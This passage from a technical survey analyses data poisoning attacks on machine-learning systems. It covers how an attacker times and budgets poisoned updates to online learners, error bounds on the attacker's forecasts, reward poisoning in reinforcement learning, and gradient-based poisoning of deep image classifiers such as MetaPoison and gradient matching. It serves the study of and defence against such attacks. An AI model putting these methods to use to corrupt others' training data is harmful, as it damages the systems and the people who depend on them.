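A single weight at least changes what the attacker does in the two-parameter example, but it has no effect in the least-squares steering problem because the greedy controller there minimizes only distance, with no penalty on its examples.

The controller needs a function of the learner's state other than distance to the target. Lessard and colleagues describe the ideal one, the minimum time needed to reach the target from each state. This is the value function of the steering problem, so a controller who knew it would need to look only one step ahead. Distance is a poor substitute because the minimum time can differ enormously between two states equally far from the target.

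The straight-line method is a crude rule that also looks only one step ahead, but on the hardest task it needed about a quarter as many steps as the greedy method. It usually avoids the region where the greedy method gets stuck because the learner can hardly move outwards. It still needed eight times as many steps as the optimal sequence.

The ideal function can be hard to find or even approximate. Lessard and colleagues give a task, from (−2, 1) to (1, 0), in which two routes satisfy the conditions for an optimal path at every moment, but one takes longer. A controller has to compare their total times to know which is better. They also point out that the minimum-time function may not be smooth. It is likely to have a kink wherever two routes tie, because a small shift in the learner's position there changes which route is best.

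Bose and colleagues face the same problem from the defender's side. The quadratic functions in their bound have the form

λ(θ) = θᵀAθ + bᵀθ

The matrix A can give each direction its own weight, and the vector b does what Q did in the one-parameter example. For mean estimation, finding the best A and b is a convex problem, so a solver won't get stuck at a poor answer. If λ could have any shape, the best bound would equal the damage done by the best possible attack, under a technical condition called strong duality. So in principle a defender loses nothing by examining a single update. But a quadratic λ may have the wrong shape, as it would for a minimum-time function with kinks.

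### Timing

The learner in the earlier example keeps 98 per cent of a displacement at each update. For an attacker who has a fixed allowance and cares only about the final model, a change made 100 steps before the end keeps 0.98¹⁰⁰ of its effect, or about 13 per cent.

Suppose the stream has 400 points and the attacker may push at 40 of them, each time with a = 1:

| Where the 40 pushes go | Final position | Average position over the stream |
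|---|---|---|
| First 40 points | 0.0004 | 0.100 |
| Every tenth point | 0.11 | 0.087 |
| Last 40 points | 0.55 | 0.032 |

Pushing at the end is more than a thousand times as effective as pushing at the start when the attacker's target is the final model, but about a third as effective when the target is the average over the stream.

If the only limit is the number of pushes, a greedy attacker uses all 40 right away, because each one brings the learner closer to the target at the next step. A larger future weight makes no difference, since the attacker is already pushing whenever it can. This is right for the average but very bad for the final model. To wait, the attacker has to know how many updates and pushes remain, and has to place some value on an unused push. If the state included those two numbers, the attacker could again look just one step ahead. In this example, the rule would be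 to do nothing until 40 points remain.

The positions Wang and Chaudhuri found for constant and slowly falling learning rates follow the same pattern, as do the best settings for their teach-and-reinforce attack. That attack can put extra changes at the start of the stream but not at the end. When only the final model counted, it most often did best with its changes spread evenly. In the linear example, even spacing moves the final learner only a fifth as far as changing the last 40 points, which may be why teach-and-reinforce did less well than the other two schedules for that goal.

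#### Falling learning rates

The argument for waiting depends on the learning rate staying roughly constant. Suppose instead that the rate at point t is c/t, so that

x′ = (1 − c/t)x + (c/t)a

The effect of a push at point t on the learner's final state is proportional to tᶜ⁻¹. If c = 1, the learner computes a plain running average, so every point counts equally and the attacker's timing doesn't matter. If c is above 1, later pushes have more effect. If c is below 1, earlier pushes have more effect because the first steps are so large that later updates never undo them.

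Wang and Chaudhuri's "fast decay" learner favors early changes. Counting only the pull from its penalty on large parameters, c is at most 0.4 in their settings, and on most of the datasets the first point has more than a hundred times as much influence on the final model as the last. The data also add some pull, which narrows the gap. Their attacks did put the changes at the start for both goals. So an attacker can't choose the timing from the goal alone, and a rule such as "wait until the end" would fail badly against this learner.

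There is little other evidence on timing. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, still lists attacks on incrementally updated models, and attacks that introduce poisoned data gradually, as subjects for future research.

### Sharing a budget across samples

The attacker's allowance may also limit the total size of the changes instead of their number. Suppose that the squares of all the pushes may add up to at most B, and that a push at point t has a lasting effect wₜ per unit. The attacker then maximizes the sum of wₜaₜ under that limit. The solution is to make each push proportional to its lasting effect:

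aₜ = wₜ / 2μ

where μ is a constant that makes the total come out at B. In the 400-point example with a constant learning rate, this moves the final learner twice as far as spending the same budget equally on every point.

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) arrive at the same formula for a different problem in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In offline reinforcement learning, a model learns how to act from a fixed record of past actions and their results. Their main baseline is an earlier attack that picks the most influential records and sets the same limit on how much each can be changed. Qiu and colleagues replace these equal limits with one limit for the whole dataset.

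The attacker estimates each record's influence from its temporal-difference error. This is the gap between the model's estimate of an action's long-term value and the value implied by the reward that followed together with the model's estimate for the next state. The attacker changes each record in proportion to the size of this error. The formula replaces wₜ, which measures how much of a push remains at the end, with a measure of how strongly a record affects training.

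They tested this on a simulated two-legged walker with four learning algorithms and seven budget settings each. In one setting, an algorithm called CQL scored 3,718 after training on clean data, 929 under the attack with equal limits and 681 under the shared budget. The paper says the shared budget lowered the score more in every configuration, but its results show this in 27 out of 28. In the exception, also with CQL, equal limits brought the score down to 859 and the shared budget only to 924. Each score is an average over five training runs with no measure of spread, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

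The temporal-difference error is also a rough guide to a record's influence, because the derivation drops two other factors and assumes that the effects of separate changes add up. In three of the seven settings with another algorithm, IQL, changing randomly chosen records did more damage than changing those with the largest errors under equal limits. The shared budget still did the most damage in all three.

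This work shows that an attacker gains by deciding on all the changes together. It doesn't show that an attacker gains by planning further ahead in time, because the formula links choices across samples without using the order of the records. An attacker on a stream may have to link choices across both samples and time, and then can't rank the samples in advance because most of them haven't arrived.

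The word "greedy" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026), a greedy attacker chooses the points to insert into a fixed dataset one by one rather than jointly. In 3,000 cases, a stronger joint solution never did worse than the greedy attack, and it caused at most about 1.16 times as much error. That gap is tiny next to the ones in Lessard and colleagues' steering tasks, but there "greedy" means looking only one step ahead, which is a largely separate issue. Wang and Chaudhuri's incremental attack, for example, chooses samples greedily but looks further ahead than one step.

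### What the disagreement comes down to

Zhang and colleagues seem to disagree with Margiotta and colleagues mostly because their attacks differed in strength. The greedy attacker in Zhang and colleagues' clustering tests gave the future no extra weight, while Margiotta and colleagues tuned that weight. Neither study shows that a tuned one-step attack and a long plan would differ much on the same problem.

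The steering results don't contradict Margiotta and colleagues either, because the greedy controller there failed on direction, not strength.

This suggests that a calibrated one-step attack might close much of the gap on Zhang and colleagues' ten real datasets, but that is an inference, and no one appears to have published the test. The closest experiment, by Margiotta and colleagues, used logistic regression on handwritten 1s and 7s, one of the ten datasets, but their attacker altered labels instead of images and they ran no planner for comparison.

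The inference is stronger for the five clustering tests. Each arriving point moves every coordinate of a cluster center the same fraction of the way toward that point, so one weight suits every direction in which the attacker might push the center. The weights could still differ between centers, and one of the datasets has five centers. A center near more of the data moves faster, and the effect of earlier points on it fades sooner.

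The logistic-regression tests are harder to predict. In these tests, a push fades slowly. At a learning rate of 0.01, with features of unit variance, clean data undo at most about 0.25% of it per update on average. Combined with the discount factor of 0.99, this suggests a weight of roughly 80 to 100 for a long attack, and less towards the end of the 300 steps. The attacker would also have to measure the target cost after the update, not before it as in the printed formula.

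But strength may not be the only problem in those five tests. The target cost depends on the angle between the learner's parameters and the target, not on the parameters' length. The same push turns short parameters more than long ones, so a planner could gain by shrinking the parameters first and turning them afterwards. A one-step attacker would see no benefit in shrinking them, whatever the weight, because shrinking leaves the angle unchanged. It is unknown whether the planners in these tests did anything like this.

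Running the calibrated attack on the same ten streams would help distinguish these explanations, and it would need far less computing than the planner. If it matched the 80-step planner everywhere, the greedy attacker failed because its attacks had the wrong strength. If it matched the planner on clustering but did worse on logistic regression, direction would be the more likely cause, and a defender who had tested such a learner only against one-step attacks would have underestimated the danger.

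## How far ahead the attacker's forecast can be trusted

The comparisons so far assume the attacker knows the learner's exact update rule, and they mostly ignore errors in the forecast of the clean data. An ordinary greedy attack simulates only one update, so it hardly needs a forecast. An 80-step plan requires forecasting 79 clean points and applying the update rule 80 times, so an error in one simulated update carries over into the next. The calibrated one-step attack also depends on a forecast, because the attacker tunes the attack's weight in long simulations.

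### What a wrong estimate of the data can cost

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on what the attacker loses by planning with an estimated data distribution P̂ in place of the true one, P:

loss ≤ γ · Cmax · ε / (1 − γ)²

- The loss is the extra discounted cost of the policy that is optimal for P̂, compared with the policy that is optimal for P. Both face data from P, and the bound holds from any starting state.
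- γ is the discount factor.
- Cmax is the highest possible running cost in one step, on a scale where the lowest is 0.
- ε is the sum, over all possible data points, of the absolute difference between their probabilities under P̂ and P. It is 0 if the two agree and 2 if they don't overlap at all.

The proof goes as follows:

1. Fix any policy, and let D be the largest gap between its total cost under P̂ and under P. The present step costs the same under both, so the gap comes from later steps.
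2. Total costs lie between 0 and Cmax/(1 − γ). Drawing the next clean point from the wrong distribution therefore changes the average future cost by at most ε/2 times Cmax/(1 − γ).
3. From the next state onwards, the gap is again at most D. Discounting both parts by one step gives D ≤ γ(εCmax/(2(1 − γ)) + D), which rearranges to D ≤ γεCmax/(2(1 − γ)²).
4. The attacker may underestimate the cost of its own policy by D and overestimate the cost of the best one by D. The loss is therefore at most 2D.

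Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), from 10 steps to 100, but it raises the multiplier, γ/(1 − γ)², from 90 to 9,900. The multiplier grows faster because a longer horizon contains more wrong draws and each of them affects more future cost.

In the published version, Zhang and colleagues call this loss the attacker's regret. They measure it against an attacker who knows P but not the actual future points.

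The finite-sample version replaces ε with an estimate based on the amount of data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ε ≤ 2√(ln(2ᴺ⁺¹/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of clean points in the attacker's sample and N is the number of different points that can occur. This assumes that N is finite and that all points are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Both versions also assume that the attacker finds the exact optimal policy for P̂. The practical planner, with its cut-off horizon and single sampled future, does not.

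Suppose only ten different points can occur and the attacker has seen 1,000. With 95 per cent confidence, ε is at most 0.15. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is then 14 times the largest total cost any policy could have. To guarantee a loss below a tenth of that total, the attacker would need about 172,000 points at γ = 0.9 and 21 million at γ = 0.99.

The problem is worse with continuous data, because a finite sample puts all its probability on points that have probability zero under a continuous distribution. ε is therefore 2 however large the sample is. The attacker can smooth the sample, but with 30 features and a density of typical smoothness, halving ε would take about 131,000 times as much data.

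The measured losses were far smaller than these worst-case figures. Even on the artificial clustering data, which were continuous, the planned attack's cost came within one per cent of the clairvoyant attack's.

Part of the slack is in the proof. It resembles the usual proof of the simulation lemma, a standard result about planning with an inaccurate model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion lets the model misplace a fresh share of the probability at every step, which soon adds up to more than all of it. They track the overlap between the two forecasts instead. After t steps, at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ of the probability still agrees. Applied to the attacker's problem, their result gives these bounds, as a share of the largest possible total cost:

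| ε | γ | Bound of Zhang and colleagues | Bound from Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 990% | 166% |

At γ = 0.99, the sharper bound also exceeds 100 per cent, and so is uninformative, unless the estimate is very good. Lobel and Parr prove that no general bound on D can be tighter. But in their worst case, one wrong transition has permanent consequences. In the clustering example, one wrong guess about a clean point shifts the forecast center by about a hundredth of the error, and the shift then fades.

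### How replanning limits the damage

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the error of a simulated future into two parts. The response error is the simulator's mistake about what happens next from a given state. The state-displacement error arises because earlier mistakes have put the simulated system in the wrong state. A poisoning attacker who replans after every observation starts each plan from the learner's true parameters, so displacement can't build up from one decision to the next, though it still builds up within each plan.

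The single cluster center from the earlier examples, again without random scatter, shows how much this helps. Suppose the attacker has the wrong average for the clean points and never corrects it:

| Attacker's estimate of the clean average | Total cost, replanning at every step | Total cost, following one fixed list of alterations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (correct) | 696 | 696 |
| 1.5 | 702 | 761 |
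| 2.0 | 720 | 956 |

An attacker who believes the average is 2 expects the clean data to pull the center back less than they do. If the attacker follows a fixed list, the center settles at 1.83 instead of the planned 2.83. Replanning lets the attacker see the shortfall and push harder, which brings the center to 2.50 and removes about nine tenths of the loss.

A real attacker would also correct the estimate as clean points arrive. Zhang and colleagues write that replanning lets the attacker adapt "without committing to an inaccurate model".

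#### When one sampled future is enough

Zhang and colleagues could have averaged over many sampled futures but found in their experiments that one was enough. For a single cluster center, one is enough because the learner is linear and the costs are squares, so the best alteration depends only on a weighted average of the future clean points, with the weights spread over dozens of them. If the points have a standard deviation of 1, using one sampled future instead of the true average changes the first alteration, which is 2.99, by only about 0.07. Over the whole attack, drawing a new future at every step adds about 0.5 to the total cost.

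Planning with a single sampled future works less well when the attacker has to wait for a rare opportunity. Suppose the attacker may alter only one of the next ten points, and the points' usefulness is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In a sampled future, the attacker can see exactly when the best point will arrive, so waiting looks safer than it is.

| How the attacker chooses the point | Average usefulness |
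|---|---|
| One sampled future, then a fixed position | 0.54 |
| One new sampled future at every step | 0.80 |
| Many sampled futures at every step | 0.85 |
| Best possible rule | 0.86 |

As before, replanning brings most of the improvement. Even an attacker who considers many possible futures falls slightly short of the best rule, because the attacker still plans for each future as if it were certain.

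### When a shorter horizon is better

A shorter planning horizon saves computing time. If the model is accurate, that is its only benefit, and Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) study how much performance is lost in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. If the model is estimated from data, a shorter horizon can also improve performance. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) attribute this to a form of overfitting in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*.

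They separate the discount factor that measures success, γ₀, from a lower one, γ, that the planner uses. For a planner who maximizes rewards between 0 and R, with n observations of every action in every state, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

loss ≤ (γ₀ − γ)R / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √(ln(2SAM/δ) / 2n)

S is the number of states and A the number of actions. M is the number of policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities, for the given rewards and γ. The planner knows the rewards and estimates only the transitions.

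The left-hand term is the loss from short-sightedness, which disappears when γ = γ₀. The right-hand term is the loss from trusting the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. A planner who ignores the future has only one candidate policy, apart from ties, because the transitions don't matter. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies become candidates as γ approaches 1. With little data, the planner may then pick a policy that looks good only because of chance patterns in the sample. But most of the growth in the bound comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ)², since M appears only inside a logarithm.

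Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each environment, they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps each. The loss fell and then rose as the planning discount factor increased. The best planning discount factor was higher with more data, but even with 50 runs it averaged no more than about 0.65. That gives an effective horizon of under three steps, compared with 100 for the true objective.

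They found the same pattern when the simulator was accurate but the planner could sample only a limited number of futures. In a simulated exploration task, they ran a tree-search planner with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sampled futures. An intermediate planning depth gave the highest reward in all three cases, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

These measured results don't imply that a poisoning attacker should plan only three steps ahead. In the random environments, every action leads to one of five states by chance, so its influence probably fades quickly, and the planner has to estimate all the transition probabilities. A white-box poisoning attacker knows how the learner responds and has to estimate only the clean data. In the cluster example, shortening the horizon to 20 steps adds 157 to the cost even with a perfect forecast, while misjudging the clean average by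 a full unit adds 24. Shortening the horizon to guard against that error would therefore add more to the cost than the error itself.

An attacker who can't see the learner's state clearly may not need to plan as far ahead. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, took 10,000 random ten-state environments and merged states so that the planner couldn't tell them apart. The horizon needed for the best policy tended to shrink as more states merged. When all ten states looked the same, considering only the immediate reward was optimal.

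They also trained programs to balance a pole on a moving cart, with varying amounts of noise in the sensor readings. Without noise, the longest horizon did best. With moderate noise, shorter horizons could beat longer ones, and with heavy noise no horizon worked. An attacker who sees a model's answers but not its parameters is in a similar position to a program with noisy readings, though neither experiment involved poisoning.

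The attacker can vary the planning horizon. Jiang and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation, building a model from part of the data and testing the resulting policy on a model built from the rest. This came close to the best fixed horizon at every sample size, although small validation samples can bias the estimates. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, according to how much model error accumulates around it. A poisoning attacker could likewise plan far ahead where the learner's behavior is well understood and less far ahead elsewhere.

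### When the attacker doesn't know the update rule

Zhang and colleagues' bound covers the attacker's errors about the data but not about the learner. An attacker who doesn't know the learner's update rule can build a substitute model and plan against that. Whether this works depends on how the substitute differs from the real learner.

Suppose the attacker of the single cluster center knows everything except the learning rate, which is really 0.01, and replans at every step:

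| Attacker's estimate of the learning rate | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,150 |
| 0.005 | 714 |
| 0.01 (correct) | 696 |
| 0.02 | 702 |
| 0.1 | 712 |

Overestimating the learning rate tenfold does the attacker little harm, because two errors largely cancel. The attacker overestimates both how far each push moves the center and how quickly the effect fades. Underestimating the rate tenfold is much worse, because the attacker expects the effect to arrive so slowly that discounting removes most of its value, and therefore pushes too weakly. The tolerance for overestimates is specific to a simple learner for which the total effect of a push doesn't depend on the learning rate. If a substitute model predicts the wrong direction of movement, replanning won't help, because the attacker repeats the same error at every step.

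Zhang and colleagues note that their reinforcement-learning method is model-free, so it can learn an attack policy even when the learner's update rule is unknown. The attacker still has to observe many updates of the real learner or of a good copy. In their experiments, the policy trained on simulations that used the correct rule, so the results don't show how well it would do without that rule.

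#### Learning the environment first

Research on reward poisoning, in which the attacker alters the rewards a reinforcement learner receives, has tested weaker assumptions. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) studies such attacks when the attacker doesn't know how the environment works. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2020 paper's method did well in experiments against several common learners.

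Rakhsha and colleagues wanted a guarantee. Their attacker knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm, and wants a series of learners to adopt a chosen policy. The attacker pays for each change to a reward and for each step on which a learner departs from that policy. The attack has two phases:

1. **Exploration.** The attacker gives the early learners random rewards, which lead them to try every action in every state often enough for the attacker to learn the environment.
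2. **Attack.** The attacker lists all the environments that are consistent with these observations, then looks for the smallest change in rewards that would make the chosen policy the best one in every environment on the list.

With suitable settings, an attacker who must explore because it lacks full knowledge can provably do not much worse than the best attack with full knowledge. The proof assumes that the learners make few mistakes in the long run, that the environment is finite and every policy reaches every state, and that the attacker faces enough learners in sequence to spread out the losses from exploration.

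The attacker relies on any competent learner eventually finding the policy with the highest rewards, so it never simulates the learner's updates. However, Rakhsha and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker who reads a learner's internal value estimates can impose a policy exponentially faster than one who doesn't adapt to the learner.

#### Attacks on data-driven control

Engineers increasingly design controllers directly from recorded data, without building a model of the system. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who alters the data before the design stage, knowing neither the system nor the design method. For linear systems whose full state the operator can measure, they prove that the attacker can alter the data so that every controller that looks stable on the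 altered data is unstable on the real system. Their simulations agreed with this result, both with and without measurement noise.

Without this knowledge, the attacker needs a large alteration to defeat every possible controller. Digge and colleagues suggest that a much smaller alteration might be enough if the attacker could estimate the likely behavior of the finished controller. Their attack alters stored data only once, so it shows that an attack can succeed without a forecast of the learner, but it does not show that this holds for an attacker altering a stream of data.

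Relying on data also exposes the attacker to deception. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who wants to disturb a control system and has to learn its behavior by watching it. While the attacker collects data, the defender temporarily changes how the system responds. The attacker then computes a plan that is optimal over an unlimited horizon for the altered system instead of the real one.

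In simulations of an aircraft, they measured the disturbance as the total squared deviation from the desired state. The attacks differed in how heavily the attacker's objective penalized large inputs:

| Penalty on large inputs | Disturbance without deception | Disturbance with deception |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Unstable | 0.00795 |
| 0.4 | 0.02284 | 0.00792 |
| 0.6 | 0.00823 | 0.00791 |
| 0.8 | 0.00806 | 0.00791 |

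Deception prevented the most damaging attack and made little difference to the mildest. It worked against two learning algorithms because the defender changed the system that both were learning. Fotiadis and colleagues assume that the defender knows the system and the attacker's objective, though the deception still weakened the attack when the defender had the objective's weights wrong. They also assume that the attacker learns only while the deception is in place. An attacker who kept collecting data afterwards could notice that the system no longer behaved as predicted and plan again.

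## Whether tracing the whole training run pays in deep networks

In most attacks on deep networks, the attacker alters part of a dataset once, and someone else later trains a network on it from scratch. The attacker makes only one decision, so the question here is how many training steps to unroll, not how long a planning horizon to use.

Researchers write the attacker's problem as one optimization inside another:

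minimize L(θ(X)) over the permitted poisons X, where θ(X) is the network that results from training on X and the clean data

L is the attacker's loss, which serves as the target cost. It may measure how far the network is from mislabeling one chosen photograph, or how well the network does on ordinary test images. Instead of a perturbation cost, these attacks usually have fixed limits on how many examples the attacker may alter and by how much.

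### How a training image affects the finished network

Training repeats an update, sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, z). Here s is the network's parameters together with anything else the optimizer keeps, and z is the poisoned data. Engstrom and colleagues use the chain rule to write the metagradient as a sum over all the updates:

dL/dz = sum over t of Aₜ · Dₜ

Dₜ is the direct effect of the poisoned data on state t, through the single update that produced it. Aₜ is the effect of a small change in state t on the attacker's final loss. The attacker calculates the last A from the finished network and then works backwards:

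Aₜ = Aₜ₊₁ · ∂hₜ/∂sₜ

A serves the same purpose as the vector p in Lessard and colleagues' steering problem, where p measured how a shift in the learner's parameters would change the time left to reach the target.

For plain gradient descent, ∂h/∂s is I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Each later update multiplies a push by this matrix, so the push fades quickly where the loss curves sharply upwards, fades slowly where the loss is nearly flat, and grows where the loss curves downwards.

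An attacker who cuts the chain after K updates starts from some partly trained network, simulates K updates and measures L there. Suppose that the network sees a poisoned image at every update, and that training undoes half of a push in one direction per update but only 1 per cent in another. The total effect of the image, as a multiple of the effect of its first use, is then:

| Updates traced | Steep direction | Flat direction |
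|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| A long run | 2 | 100 |

Suppose that brightening one pixel helps the attacker by 3 units through the steep direction and hurts by 1 unit through the flat one. An attacker who traces only two updates gets a sum of about +2.5 and brightens the pixel. Tracing the whole run gives −94, so the attacker should have darkened it. Tracing twelve updates is enough to get the sign right, with a sum of about −5.

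The size of the sum matters much less than its sign. Most of the attacks in this section adjust the poisons using the direction of the gradient and hardly its scale, then clip the result to the permitted range. The attacker therefore loses almost nothing if a short trace underestimates every effect by the same factor, but a short trace does harm when it gets their relative sizes wrong. The greedy attacker in Zhang and colleagues' clustering tests failed because it pushed too weakly, a problem that mostly disappears here.

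### Two hundred updates, then two, then none

The earliest gradient-based attacks didn't simulate training. If a learner has a convex loss and trains until the gradient is zero, the attacker can use that condition to work out how the final parameters shift when a training point moves. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, point out that this takes memory proportional to the square of the number of parameters and time proportional to the cube. Their test network had more than 450,000 parameters, so the matrix needed for this calculation would alone fill about 800 gigabytes. Deep networks also rarely train to the exact minimum that the method assumes.

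They replaced full training with a short run, usually 60 to 200 updates in their tests, and traced the effect of each poisoned point back through the whole run. To avoid storing every set of parameters, they recovered the earlier ones by running gradient descent in reverse. This reversal is approximate because it computes each gradient at the later parameters instead of the earlier ones. In a direction where each update closes 1 per cent of the remaining distance to the minimum, 200 reversed steps fall about 2 per cent short of the true starting point, and at 10 per cent per update they fall 87 per cent short.

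The attack worked on small models. On a spam dataset, an attacker who controlled 15 per cent of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30 per cent, and that of a network with ten hidden neurons to as much as 25 per cent. But adding ten poisoned images to about 1,000 clean ones had no significant effect on the 450,000-parameter network, which classified handwritten digits, although the same kind of attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2 to 4.3 per cent. Muñoz-González and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that deep networks resist poisoning better.

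#### MetaPoison

Three years later, much shorter traces succeeded against deep networks. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack meant to make a network classify one particular photograph, say of a bird, as a dog. The attacker makes barely visible changes to some of the dog photographs in the training set and leaves their labels alone.

The attack traces only two updates at a time, out of about 80,000 in a training run, but from many starting points. The attacker keeps 24 networks at different stages of training, simulates two updates on each, and adjusts the poisons to lower the attacker's average loss across the networks. Each network then trains for another epoch (one pass through the data) on clean images, and restarts from random parameters when its training run ends.

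Huang and colleagues give three reasons for such a short trace:

- Shaban and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, the error from cutting the chain shrinks exponentially as K grows.
- Numerical errors build up with every additional step.
- An exact gradient for one training run fits the poisons to that run's random starting parameters and data order, which the attacker can't know in advance.

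The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because in the flat direction above the error shrinks exponentially but by only 1 per cent per step. An attacker who traces two updates misses 98 per cent of the total effect, and would need to trace 230 to come within 10 per cent of it.

The third has better support. Poisons made with a single network were ineffective, and the success rate rose as more networks were used, levelling off at around 24 networks. Restarting the networks from new random parameters also raised the success rate, from 51 to 60 per cent.

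Huang and colleagues also varied how many training updates the attack traces. The poisons were clearly worse with one update than with more, about equally good with two to nine, and slightly better with 12. This supports tracing two updates to save computation, but a test that stops at 12 can't rule out a gain from tracing thousands.

In their training curves, the poisons on average never made the simulated networks mislabel the target within two updates, but only pushed them in that direction. The short trace still works because a real network meets the same poisons in each of its 200 epochs, and the small pushes add up. The attacker's two-update loss stopped improving after about 25 rounds of adjustment, while the poisons' effect on fully trained networks kept growing up to round 200. So the attacker can't judge from the short trace alone how strong the finished attack will be.

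With 1 per cent of the images altered, the attack succeeded 40 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the network and the classes.

#### Matching gradients without simulating training

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, dropped the simulation altogether. If the attacker could add the target photograph to the training set with the wrong label, the network would simply learn the mistake. The threat model forbids this, so the attacker looks for small changes to other images that produce a similar gradient. At one fixed, already trained network, the attacker minimizes

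1 − cos(gradient of the mislabeled target, total gradient of the poisons)

When the training gradient on the poisons points the same way as the gradient of the attacker's loss, a network that learns from the poisons also lowers the attacker's loss. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the overall training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's gradient throughout training, and the steps are small enough, training leads to a point where the attacker's loss has zero gradient. The attacker arranges this alignment at only one set of parameters, so it isn't guaranteed to last. Geiping and colleagues measured it on a poisoned ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, and found that it stayed positive on average throughout training. In a network trained on clean data, it was negative for most of training.

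They compared this attack with MetaPoison and with two older methods, which make the poisons resemble the target in the network's internal features. The attacker could alter 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes:

| Attack | Updates traced | Success, 6-layer network | Success, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 0 | 86% | 90% |
| MetaPoison | 2 | 35% | 42.5% |
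| Bullseye (features) | 0 | 79% | 4% |
| Poison Frogs (features) | 0 | 52.5% | 1% |

On ResNet-18, the best attack and the two worst attacks don't trace the training run at all. What the attacker measures at a single point evidently mattered more than whether it looked two updates past that point. Similarly, the calibrated one-step attack did well because its local rule stayed useful along the learner's whole path.

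The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning depth, however, because the gradient-matching attack also accounted for data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of images during training, while MetaPoison ran in its original form, which did not. Accounting for augmentation raised the gradient-matching attack's success from 32.5 to 91 per cent against a network that used it.

The difference in computation is less open to doubt. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison needs as much computing as about 8,900 epochs of training, while their own attack, gradient matching, needs about as much as one. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, they estimated that MetaPoison would take over 500 days on one graphics processor and gradient matching less than four hours, a ratio of at least 3,000. When gradient matching altered 0.05 per cent of the images,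 ResNet-18 mislabeled the target 80 per cent of the time.

Another approach without simulation uses adversarial examples, images with small changes that fool an already trained network. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found that a classifier trained on such images with their original labels can't classify natural images. These poisons did more damage than ones designed for poisoning. But Fowl and colleagues were considering dataset owners who want to publish their data without letting others train on it. Such owners can alter every image, whereas most poisoning attackers control only a small share.

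### Tracing every update

By 2021, the successful attacks on deep networks traced two training updates or none. In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY, a method that calculates the exact metagradient through a complete training run.

Working backwards requires the network's state at every update, in reverse order, and storing all of these states takes too much memory. REPLAY saves only a few and reruns parts of the training to recover the rest. It divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then divides the last segment in the same way, and so on, until k consecutive states are in memory. After tracing the effect back through those states, it deletes them and recovers the ones that came before. The reruns reproduce the original states exactly because the order of the data and every other random choice are fixed.

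For T updates, this takes k · logₖ(T) saved states and 1 + logₖ(T) training runs. With T = 4,096 and k = 8, the logarithm is 4, so the attacker saves 32 states and trains five times. Other choices of k trade memory for time:

| Method | Saved states | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 4,096 | 1 |
| REPLAY, k = 64 | 128 | 3 |
| REPLAY, k = 8 | 32 | 5 |
| REPLAY, k = 2 | 24 | 13 |

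Suppose a model has 2 billion parameters and is trained with the optimizer Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter. Each saved state, made up of the parameters and their averages, takes 24 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. Saving all 4,096 states would take about 98 terabytes, compared with less than 1 terabyte for 32 states.

The table doesn't include the computation needed for the derivatives. Ordinary training uses a backward pass to find the gradient, and finding the metagradient requires a backward pass over that backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations. Engstrom and colleagues also couldn't use much of the specialized software that speeds up normal training.

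One metagradient gives the effect of a small change to each number the attacker controls. In the poisoning experiment, the attacker controlled 1,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, so testing a small change to each number separately would take about three million training runs.

#### The attack on overall accuracy

Engstrom and colleagues applied this to a harder goal than misclassifying one photograph. Their attacker wants to lower a network's accuracy on all test images without knowing which images those will be. The attacker may alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5 per cent) in any way that leaves a valid image and label.

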